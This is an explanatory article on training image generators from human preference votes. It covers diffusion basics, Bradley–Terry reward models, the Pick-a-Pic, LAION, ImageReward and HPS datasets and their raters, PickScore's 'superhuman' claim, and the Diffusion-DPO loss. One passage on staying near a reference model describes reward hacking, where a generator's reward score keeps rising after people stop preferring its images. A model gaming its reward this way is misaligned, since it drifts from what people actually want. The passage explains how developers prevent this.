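# Training image generators on public preferences, and adapting them to individual users

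## How image generators are trained, and where people's preferences enter

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains, or closely related flow-matching models. Developers first train the generator on a very large collection of captioned images, so that it learns what things look like and which words go with them. They then adjust it so that its pictures look good, which requires some record of what people like. This record is often a large set of votes, in which many people each saw two images for the same prompt and picked one. Developers usually pool the votes, so every user gets the same standard of beauty, though some newer systems add a layer that fits the individual user.

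### From noise to a picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out a recipe that later generators build on. Take a photograph and add a little random noise, then a little more, a thousand times over, until almost nothing of the photograph survives. The state of the image after $t$ steps has a simple formula:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

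Here $x_0$ is the photograph, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases. Each round of training picks a photograph, a step and some noise at random, and mixes the photograph with the noise by this formula. A neural network then estimates the noise from the mixture. The training error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise.

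Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the picture, the program subtracts a small part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats. Ho and colleagues saw the large features of an image appear first and the details last. Their model took no prompt and produced faces, bedrooms or churches like the ones in its training set. A text-to-image model also gives the network a numerical encoding of the prompt at every step, so the estimate depends on the words. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so anyone collecting votes can always generate two candidates to compare.

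### The stages of training

Pretraining is the stage in which a generator is trained on a very large collection of captioned images. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) used 1.1 billion images to pretrain Meta's generator of the same name. The training error at this stage measures only how well the network estimates noise in the collection's images, so a dull snapshot counts as much as a fine photograph. Dai and colleagues suspected that a well-pretrained model can already make beautiful images but doesn't do so reliably.

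The later stages try to fix that. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) gives the standard sequence as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of images), then preference training. Real pipelines can be longer. Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, describe five stages for a generator from the company Krea:

- pretraining on billions of images, at rising resolution
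- "midtraining" on sources that the developers picked for quality and range of style
- supervised fine-tuning on a small set that people selected by hand
- preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse images
- reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes images, other networks score them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely

People's preferences enter in the last three stages, though the form changes from one to the next.

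### Showing and ranking

In supervised fine-tuning, the generator learns to imitate expert demonstrations, which are images that a skilled person chose or made. Dai and colleagues began with billions of images and used automatic filters, some based on signals such as the number of likes, to cut the pool to 200,000. Annotators with general training reduced it to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography then kept 2,000. The team fine-tuned the model on these for at most 15,000 steps, because longer runs narrowed the model's range. In side-by-side tests with five raters per pair, the tuned model's image beat the pretrained model's on visual appeal 82.9% of the time on a standard set of prompts, and 91.2% on a set based on real users' requests. Against SDXL 1.0, a strong public model at the time, the win rate on the standard set was 68.4%.

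That is a lot to gain from 2,000 pictures, but the gain is towards a particular style. Annotators had guidelines to look for dynamic lighting, vibrant colours, strong contrast and compositions that follow the rule of thirds, and to avoid monochrome images, which excludes much admired photography. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the selection is "subjective and culturally dependent".

Comparing two images takes much less effort from a person. The generator makes two images for a prompt, and a rater says which is better or calls a tie. The approach came from research on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to handle tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Their raters were contractors who read a one-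 or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips a second or two long, and took 3 to 5 seconds over each choice. The experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

Votes are attractive for training image generators for similar reasons. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, identifies the need for high-quality data as the practical limit on supervised fine-tuning. Voters don't have to produce images themselves, so developers can collect votes from volunteers and ordinary users. Each vote also includes a rejected image, which indicates what to make less likely, information that a demonstration doesn't provide. Because the rejected image usually came from a generator, it tends to show the faults that generators have.

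Many votes can come from few people. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024) lists 851,000 choices in Pick-a-Pic, made by web users as they used image generators, and 798,000 in HPD v2, made by hired experts. HPD v2 had 57 raters, according to *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026), so each made about 14,000 choices on average.

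Comparisons also have limits. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested comparisons and demonstrations on nine video games. They point out that comparisons, unlike imitation, can take a system much beyond the skill of the person teaching it. But comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time, and people can only compare what the system already does. In two games that need a lot of exploration, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, comparisons alone produced no progress. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

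The problem is milder for images, because a pretrained image generator has a far wider repertoire than a novice game player, but it remains. If both candidates have the same glossy lighting, voters can't express a preference for any other kind. This is a good reason to do supervised fine-tuning first, so that the generator regularly produces better images for people to compare.

### Turning votes into scores

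A generator cannot train on a heap of votes as it stands, at least not without some rule that says what a vote means. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. It gives every image a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers image A to image B depends on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

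The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two images have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring image a chance of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. As with chess ratings, only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every image's score would not change any prediction.

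In a chess league everyone plays many games, and the scores follow directly from the results. Votes on generated content are much sparser. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make this point about text: on one leaderboard that ranks chatbots, each of 130 models took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, while in preference training each response typically appears in a single comparison. Developers also need scores for images that nobody has seen yet. They therefore train a network, the reward model, which takes an image and usually its prompt and returns a score. For each vote the training error is

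$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The error is 0.31 if the preferred image's score is 1 higher than the other's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. Training reduces the error by raising the preferred image's score relative to the other's, so raters never have to give an absolute mark. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a preference for each option. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the choice is easy.

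Wu and colleagues tested how well several reward models predict people's choices, using three datasets. The best model, HPS v2, agreed with the raters 71.3% of the time on average. Some of the remaining disagreement is the model's error and some is people disagreeing with one another, but this figure alone doesn't show how much is due to each.

### One score means one taste

Giving each image a single score requires strong assumptions about people, which Sun and colleagues spell out. First, every item has one fixed true value. Second, each annotator perceives that value with some personal deviation and picks whichever item then looks better. Third, the difference between the two deviations is drawn independently from the same logistic distribution for every pair. Together, these assumptions yield exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater's taste therefore appears only as random error around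 a value that everybody shares. This is the shared-taste assumption, and the resulting ordering is a population-level preference, meaning the pooled judgement of many people treated as a single person's.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters always choose muted colours and 40 always choose saturated ones. In a second group of 100, every rater chooses muted colours 60% of the time. If nobody records who cast each vote, the data from the two groups are identical, and the model gives muted images a lead of 0.41 in both cases. The first group would be best served by two different generators, or by one that can tell the two kinds of rater apart, but collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of annotator behind them, and that rankings of three or more items are necessary.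 It also notes that human preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which cannot be reproduced by giving each item a single score.

The pooled score can also contradict the majority's preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, standard preference learning combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose 60 raters rank three images A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Image A earns 120 points and B earns 140, so B ranks first even though 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B.

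The assumption is more reasonable for some judgements than for others. Lee and colleagues distinguish prompt following and legible text, which a developer can check against the request, from aesthetics, which they call inherently subjective. If the prompt asked for three cats and the picture has two, a dissenting rater probably made a mistake, but preferring the darker of two portraits is not a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the wider field, lists instructions, cultural context and time pressure among the things that shape any vote.

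### Staying near the reference model

With a reward model in hand, a developer could simply train the generator to score as high as possible. But the reward model saw a limited set of images, and far from those its scores mean little. Push hard enough and the score keeps rising after people have stopped liking the results better, a failure that researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. The usual protection is to keep a frozen copy of the generator from before preference training, the reference model, and to penalise the new version for departing from it. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives the goal as maximising

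$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(x\mid y)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid y)\big)$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ the prompt, $\pi_\theta$ the generator in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. Some methods, Diffusion-DPO among them, skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly, but they keep the reference model and the Bradley–Terry rule.

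The choice of $\beta$ also affects how often the generator makes the images a minority prefers. The ideal solution to the formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each image by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. In the split-audience example, suppose the reference model makes muted and saturated pictures equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned generator makes muted ones 60% of the time, which matches the votes. With $\beta = 0.1$, it makes them 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a weak penalty can still turn a modest majority preference into a nearly uniform style.

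### Taste and content

One remedy is to fit the generator to the person, but "personalisation" has two meanings. In much of the literature it means teaching a generator about a particular thing. Two well-known methods, DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, start from a few photographs of, say, someone's dog, and afterwards the generator can put that dog in new scenes. It may still have no information on whether the user likes film grain or clean studio light. Maerten and colleagues separate this kind of personalisation from personalising to taste, which concerns how a picture looks and feels and how well its parts fit together, whatever it shows. Two people can type the same prompt and want different images. Maerten and colleagues argue that most preference datasets are little help with this because they effectively treat variation between users as noise and average it away.

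## Pick-a-Pic: collecting votes from people who use image generators

Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of votes on generated images, is one of the datasets that average over users in this way. Each vote carries an anonymous user ID, but the researchers who collected the votes wanted to measure general preference. They worked at Tel Aviv University and Stability AI, the company that trained the Stable Diffusion generators. A company with a popular generator can log what its customers choose, but outside researchers had no large, open record of such choices. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) describe the web app they built to collect one and PickScore, the reward model they trained on the votes.

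### One round of voting

A user types a prompt and the app shows two images. The user picks one, or declares a tie if neither is clearly better. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user keeps choosing between pairs until they change the prompt. Somebody who wants one good picture of "a panda bear as a mad scientist", a real prompt from the dataset, may produce ten or twenty comparisons.

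The team tried three layouts in a pilot: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The third did best on both user engagement and agreement between raters.

The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early versions of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. These models are closely related, so the votes only show people's preferences among the kinds of images that Stable Diffusion models could produce in 2023. The app also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. High values tend to give more vivid images, and voters usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to those made at a scale of 3.

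Kirstain and colleagues' main argument for the app is that its users had a personal motive, since they wrote the prompts themselves and wanted the pictures. A paid worker who compares two images for a stranger's prompt has to guess what the stranger wanted. Using the prompt writers' own votes is a real advantage, but it also means that each vote mixes two judgements: whether the image matches an idea that only the user knows, and whether it looks good.

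### Recruitment and filtering

The team advertised the app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account and agreed to have their prompts and choices published. The team monitored the logs and banned people who generated pornographic or otherwise unsafe content, ran several copies of the app at once, or voted implausibly fast. It also blocked prompts that contained forbidden phrases. The team limited each user to 1,000 interactions but raised the limit from time to time.

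By the time of the paper, the app had gathered 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users. The experiments used a filtered version with 583,747 training comparisons on 37,523 prompts from 4,375 users, or about 133 comparisons per user and 16 per prompt. The team later released a version with more than a million comparisons. Diffusion-DPO used Pick-a-Pic votes to train a generator directly.

For validation and testing, the team sampled 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, took one comparison per prompt, and split these comparisons into two sets of 500. Each user therefore counts only once in the test set, while many contributed multiple comparisons to the training set. None of the 1,000 prompts appear in the training data.

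### From votes to PickScore

PickScore starts from CLIP, a network that researchers had trained on captioned images from the web. CLIP turns a text into a list of numbers and an image into another list of the same length, and the two lists align when the text fits the image. With $x$ for the image and $y$ for the prompt, the score is

$$s(x,y) = T\; E_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{txt}}(y)$$

where $E_{\text{img}}$ and $E_{\text{txt}}$ produce the two lists, the dot is the inner product (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results), and $T$ is a scaling factor that CLIP learns. Before any training on votes, this number measures only how well the picture matches the words. Kirstain and colleagues adjusted the network so that it also reflects which of two matching pictures people choose.

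For two images with the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry rule turns the scores into predicted probabilities, $\hat p_1$ that the user prefers the first and $\hat p_2$ that the user prefers the second. The training error compares these with the vote, which $p_1$ and $p_2$ record:

$$L = p_1(\log p_1 - \log \hat p_1) + p_2(\log p_2 - \log \hat p_2)$$

If the user chose the first image, then $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$, and the error reduces to $-\log \hat p_1$, the usual error for a reward model. A tie sets both to 0.5. The error is then zero when the two scores are equal, about 0.12 when they differ by 1, and about 0.86 when they differ by 3. The model therefore learns from a tie to give the two images closer scores.

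Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that prompts occurring more than 50 times make up 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic but 34.9% of the comparisons. To stop the model from overfitting to these prompts, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs. A prompt with 100 comparisons then counts for about as much in total as a prompt with one, and the most repeated prompts' share of the total weight falls from 34.9% to roughly 4.7%.

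Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each, slightly less than one pass through the data, and took under an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. The team also tried a variant closer to CLIP's original training, in which the other images in the batch serve as extra wrong answers. Its test accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 70.5% for the simpler method.

### What "superhuman" means here

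Kirstain and colleagues report that PickScore predicts users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts, and call this superhuman performance. (Stability AI's blog post *Pick-a-Pic* gives PickScore's accuracy as 70.2%.) Under their accuracy measure, a prediction earns one point if it matches the user's answer, half a point if exactly one of the two is a tie, and nothing otherwise. PickScore predicts a tie when its probabilities for the two images are close enough, and the team chose the cut-off that worked best on the validation set.

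This scoring explains why chance is 56.8% and not 50%. A program that called every pair a tie would earn half a point for each pair where the user had made a choice and a full point for each tie. With 68 ties among the 500 test pairs, it would score exactly 56.8%, which is probably where the figure comes from. An aesthetics predictor from LAION, a non-profit founded in Germany that publishes open datasets and models, also scored 56.8%, so it may have done no better than calling everything a tie.

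The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers. They saw the prompt and the two images but didn't know what the user had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge this and say "superhuman" means better than an annotator without that context. PickScore lacked the context too, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but it tested how well each could guess strangers' choices. It doesn't show whether PickScore judges pictures better than a person does. A more informative comparison would be with how often users repeat their own choice when they see the same pair again, which the team didn't measure.

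A model of average taste has an advantage over people in guessing which image a user chose, even if it perceives the images no better than they do. Suppose 70% of users would choose image A. A program that always answers A will match a randomly chosen user 70% of the time, while a random person from the same crowd who answers by personal taste will match only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for an earlier score, HPS v1. The task was to find the image that a user had picked from a group of up to four. The model was right 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people and 26.1% for random guessing.

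PickScore's lead of 2.5 percentage points is also small for a test of 500 pairs, where each accuracy figure has a sampling error of roughly 2 points. The much smaller error that Kirstain and colleagues report for the 70.5% covers only the variation between three training runs. It is safer to conclude that PickScore guesses about as well as an uninformed person, and clearly better than anything else available at the time.

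PickScore was also useful for choosing among generated images. For each of 100 test prompts, the team generated 100 images, using 5 starting noises and 20 templates that added phrases such as "award-winning, professional" to the prompt. Annotators preferred the image PickScore scored highest to one made from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time, to CLIP's top-scoring image 71.3% of the time, and to the LAION predictor's top-scoring image 85.1% of the time. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often selects a prettier image than CLIP does, sometimes one that follows the prompt less faithfully.

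### Who the voters were

The app's users were people who saw a post on social media in 2023, had a Gmail or Discord account, and enjoyed making pictures with an experimental tool. Nothing about the app made this group resemble the public, and the paper does not report users' ages, genders or countries. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that users' biases may carry over into the data and that some users may have voted carelessly.

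Heavy users also have more influence. Someone who reaches the limit of 1,000 interactions supplies 1,000 times as many votes as someone who tries the app once. The correction for popular prompts gives each prompt about the same total weight, so a user's influence on PickScore depends mostly on how many different prompts they wrote. People who write many prompts therefore still influence it far more than people who write few.

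Other widely used scores have their own peculiar electorates:

| Score | Raters | Recruitment | Instructions | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics predictor (2022) | Photo-contest voters, about 210 ratings per photo; 294 and 18 AI enthusiasts | Scraped contest site; Discord bot; LAION volunteers | Score from 1 to 10; contest votes relative to a theme | No survey; probably mostly Western |
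| HPS v1 (2023) | 2,659 users, at most 267 choices each | Chat logs of a Discord channel | None | – |
| PickScore (2023) | 4,375 users in the training set | Social media posts | Pick the preferred image or declare a tie | – |
| ImageReward (2023) | Paid annotators, one per prompt | Annotation company, with an agreement test | Long written criteria | 95.8% with at least college-level education |
| HPS v2 (2023) | 57 paid contractors | Hired after a ranking test | Rank by appeal and match to the prompt, with rules for conflicts | 32 women, 25 men; 50 aged 35 or under; 50 with college or university education |
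| HPSv3 (2025) | 9 to 19 annotators per pair; Midjourney users | Entry test against artists' choices; Discord records | Judge aesthetics, match to the prompt and coherence | – |

### Volunteers and enthusiasts

The LAION aesthetics predictor is the oldest and most informal of these scores. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces its origins through code repositories, a blog post and an unlisted YouTube video. Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher who founded LAION, made it alone. It is a small network that takes CLIP's numerical representation of an image, without the prompt, and returns a score from 1 to 10.

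Three sets of ratings went into it. The largest, AVA, holds 255,530 photographs from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site for photography contests, rated between 2002 and 2012. The second, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, holds 146,372 generated images that volunteers made and rated through a Discord bot. The third has 26,730 images containing logos, which 18 volunteers rated. Schuhmann gave the three sets equal weight because the results looked best to him.

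In Simulacra, the 50 most active of the 294 volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. On average, each of them gave about 34 times as many as each of the remaining volunteers. The typical image has one rating. According to the dataset's documentation, the participants were mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts whose taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

The contest photographs have many more raters, about 210 per image, but contest voters judged how good a photograph was for a theme, such as skyscapes, and themes with negative emotions such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor treats all of these scores as measures of how much people liked the image. It also learns only the average score for each photograph, which erases the difference between a picture that divided voters and one that everybody found mediocre. The AVA paper kept the full spread of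 votes and found that the photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional.

HPS v1 also collected choices from enthusiasts, but they didn't know they were rating images for a reward model. On a Discord server for Stable Diffusion, users typed a prompt to a bot, received several images and sent one back for refinement. Wu, Sun and colleagues downloaded the chat history and counted the returned image as the preferred one, which gave 25,205 choices. Like Pick-a-Pic's votes, these come from people who had a picture in mind. The choices were spread more evenly across users than in Simulacra, with the most active user supplying about 1% of them.

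### Paid raters and their instructions

Paid raters follow instructions that settle some questions of taste in advance. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked with a professional annotation company. Annotators marked each image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the prompt, and fidelity, meaning that objects have the right shape and number of parts. They ticked boxes for problems such as deformed bodies or violent content, then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt. The software rejected rankings that contradicted the marks. In two months this produced 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts.

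Annotators had written guidelines for cases where the criteria conflicted. Fidelity and harmlessness usually outranked matching the prompt, and an unrealistic number of legs counted as an error. Penalising extra or missing legs makes sense for a photograph of a horse, but a rule of this kind could count against deliberately distorted or surreal pictures. Annotators got a Chinese machine translation with each prompt and were advised to search the web for Western artists they didn't recognise. To get the job, they had to pass a test of how well they agreed with the researchers and other annotators.

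HPS v2 has the best-documented raters of the group. It hired 50 labelers at 20 yuan an hour and 7 quality checkers at 25, and published their gender, age and education. The paper says the raters had no special training in art appreciation, although some dataset comparisons, including one in the paper, call them experts. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61% were hired. Candidates who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their decisions well, a more tolerant policy than ImageReward's.

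Its 798,090 choices come from roughly 111,500 rankings, or about 2,000 per person. In the training set, one person ranked four images for each prompt, and each ranking yields six pairs. Raters were instructed to consider both "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" and to place an attractive, undistorted image above a blurry or distorted one that followed the prompt better.

Many of the prompts came from a public collection of prompts by Stable Diffusion users, in which 28.5% mention the art website ArtStation and 15% mention the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences to make them fairer and clearer, which removed much of the requested style. For example, a request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting in the style of two named artists became a request for a regal depiction of Isis. When a prompt specifies no style,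 each generator uses its default, so the resulting score partly measures which default style raters prefer.

### Selecting for agreement

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in selecting annotators for agreement. Its dataset contains 1.17 million comparisons and includes images from newer generators and high-quality photographs. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs, and prospective annotators then had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 of those pairs. Someone who agrees with the artists 80% of the time has a 63% chance of passing on one attempt, and someone who agrees 65% of the time has a 12% chance.

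Between 9 and 19 of the successful candidates then judged each pair, and the team trained only on pairs where confidence in the shared answer exceeded 95%. The team also added records of which images Midjourney users had selected on Discord, without filtering them this way. Ma and colleagues present the high agreement, which averaged 76.5% against 59.9% for the HPS v2 data, as a sign of quality. That is reasonable for errors such as a sixth finger, but for taste, the procedure first removes many of the people who see things differently and then removes the pairs on which the remaining people disagree.

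HPSv3 accounts for uncertainty by predicting a bell curve for each image, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single number. It calculates the probability of a preference by averaging over both images' curves, so a wide spread moves the prediction towards 50%. However, it still doesn't record which people prefer which image.

The choice of raters shows up when researchers test a score on somebody else's data. The first column of this table comes from Kirstain and colleagues and the other two from the HPS v2 paper:

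| Accuracy (%) | Pick-a-Pic test set | ImageReward test set | HPS v2 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 |
| HPS v1 | 66.7 | 61.2 | 77.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 62.9 | 79.8 |
| HPS v2 | – | 65.7 | 83.3 |
| One person predicting another | 68.0 | 65.3 | 78.1 |

Each score does best, or nearly best, at predicting votes from the raters it was trained on. ImageReward does as well as a person on its own test set, but on Pick-a-Pic it barely beats CLIP, which had no preference training and scored 60.8%. On the HPS v2 test set it does worse than the LAION predictor, which doesn't take the prompt as input. Differences in taste between the groups of raters are one possible reason. Kirstain and colleagues also mention the size and type of the underlying networks, the amount of data and the kinds of images, but they didn't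 separate the effects of these causes.

Accuracies in different columns are not comparable, because some test sets contain easier pairs. In the HPS v2 data, raters agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. A model can therefore reach high accuracy mainly by telling good generators from bad ones, whereas current generators mostly produce pairs that are closer in quality, where the choice depends more on taste.

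### Scores and leaderboards in 2026

Researchers still use LAION's older aesthetics predictor to judge generated images, and they fine-tune generators on the roughly 625,000 web images that it scores at 6.5 or higher. LAION had released no successor as of January 2026, according to Taylor and colleagues. About 1.2 billion images with scores of 4.5 or higher supplied the pretraining data for the first versions of Stable Diffusion, so the taste of contest photographers and Discord volunteers influenced those models long before any preference training. Auditors have since found marked biases in which images and people such scores favour.

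In 2026 Maerten and colleagues used the LAION predictor, ImageReward and HPSv3 as baselines for predicting individual taste, along with two newer quality models, Q-Align and DeQA. Their choice shows what researchers treat as standard, but it's harder to tell what companies use, since many have become more secretive about their training data. Maerten and colleagues also warn that reward models trained on old images may cause new generators to repeat old faults. PickScore's training images, for example, all come from generators from 2023 or earlier.

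Public voting leaderboards use the same kind of vote to rank whole generators. A visitor enters or receives a prompt, sees two images from unnamed generators and picks one. Artificial Analysis and LMArena, two organisations that compare AI models, have both run leaderboards of this type for text-to-image systems. A common way to turn the votes into a ranking is the Elo system from chess, in which generator A's expected share of wins against generator B depends on their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

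$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each vote, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was unexpected. The ratings again follow the Bradley–Terry rule, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss.

Kirstain and colleagues built a ranking of this kind from 14,000 Pick-a-Pic votes on 45 generator versions (four base models at different guidance scales). Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes, they shuffled the votes and repeated the calculation 50 times. They then replaced the users' votes with each reward model's predictions. The ratings based on PickScore correlated with those from real users at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for HPS v1, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP. PickScore had an advantage because it was trained on votes from users of the same app.

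Fréchet inception distance (FID), the older standard for comparing generators, did much worse than PickScore. FID measures how closely the statistics of a set of generated images match those of real photographs. The team asked annotators to rank images that nine versions of Stable Diffusion had generated from captions of everyday photographs. PickScore's ranking correlated with the annotators' at 0.917 and FID's at −0.900, so FID put the generators in nearly the reverse order. Kirstain and colleagues suspect this is because raising the guidance scale makes pictures more vivid, which people tend to like, but less similar to ordinary photographs, which FID penalises.

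## Diffusion-DPO: training a generator directly on the votes

PickScore scores finished images but doesn't change the generators. In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) used Pick-a-Pic's votes to fine-tune a generator without first training a reward model. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique introduced for language models earlier that year. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) lists Stable Diffusion 3 among the models that use this approach.

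### From a reward to a training error

The derivation starts from the generator $\pi^*$ that best meets the usual goal of preference training, a high reward with a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\pi^*(x\mid y) = \frac{1}{Z(y)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the prompt and $r$ the reward. $Z(y)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it, because that would mean summing over every possible image, but $Z(y)$ depends only on the prompt.

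DPO's trick is to solve this equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid y)} + \beta \log Z(y)$$

Any generator therefore implies a reward, which is high for images it makes more often than the reference model does and low for images it makes less often. Developers can adjust the generator until these implied rewards explain the votes, instead of training a separate network for this.

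The Bradley–Terry rule needs only the difference between two rewards. Both images in a pair have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(y)$ cancels. With $x^w$ for the winner and $x^l$ for the loser, the training error for one vote is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^w\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^l\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid y)}\right)$$

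This is the same error that reward models use, with the implied reward in place of the score.

The derivation could stop here for a language model, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. But a diffusion model can reach the same image by many denoising paths, so the image's probability is a sum over all of them, which would take too much computation. Wallace and colleagues avoided computing this sum with one change to the goal and two approximations.

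Diffusion-DPO applies the penalty to the whole path from pure noise to finished image. The divergence between two models' paths is never smaller than the divergence between their finished images, so this is a stricter version of the original penalty. The training error now contains an average over all the paths that could have led to each image. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, moving that average outside it can only make the error larger (Jensen's inequality). Minimising this larger error still pushes the original one down. The larger error also splits into single denoising steps, so training can pick one step at random for each pair. Finally, Diffusion-DPO makes noisy images by adding noise to the finished ones, as in ordinary diffusion training, rather than reconstructing those the generator would have passed through.

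At a single step, the probabilities reduce to errors in estimating noise, which gives the final loss:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega(\lambda_t)\big[\,(\|\varepsilon^w-\varepsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t)\|^2-\|\varepsilon^w-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_t,t)\|^2)$$
$$\qquad\qquad -\,(\|\varepsilon^l-\varepsilon_\theta(x^l_t,t)\|^2-\|\varepsilon^l-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_t,t)\|^2)\,\big]\Big)$$

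The symbols are:

- $x^w_t$ and $x^l_t$: the winner and the loser with the amount of noise that belongs to step $t$
- $\varepsilon^w$ and $\varepsilon^l$: the noise that went into each
- $\varepsilon_\theta$: the estimate of that noise by the network in training
- $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$: the reference model's estimate (both networks also receive the prompt)
- $\|\cdot\|^2$: the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate
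- $T$: the number of denoising steps
- $\omega(\lambda_t)$: an optional weight that depends on $\lambda_t$, the ratio of signal to noise at step $t$
- $\mathbb{E}$: the average over pairs, steps and noise
- $\sigma$ and $\beta$: the logistic function and the strength of the penalty, as before

Developers usually keep $\omega$ constant and merge $\beta T\omega$ into one scale factor. Flow-matching models estimate a velocity instead of the noise. The velocity is the direction and speed at which a noisy image should change. *ColorFLUX* (2026), a paper on colouring old photographs, gives the loss for these models, which replaces noise errors with velocity errors.

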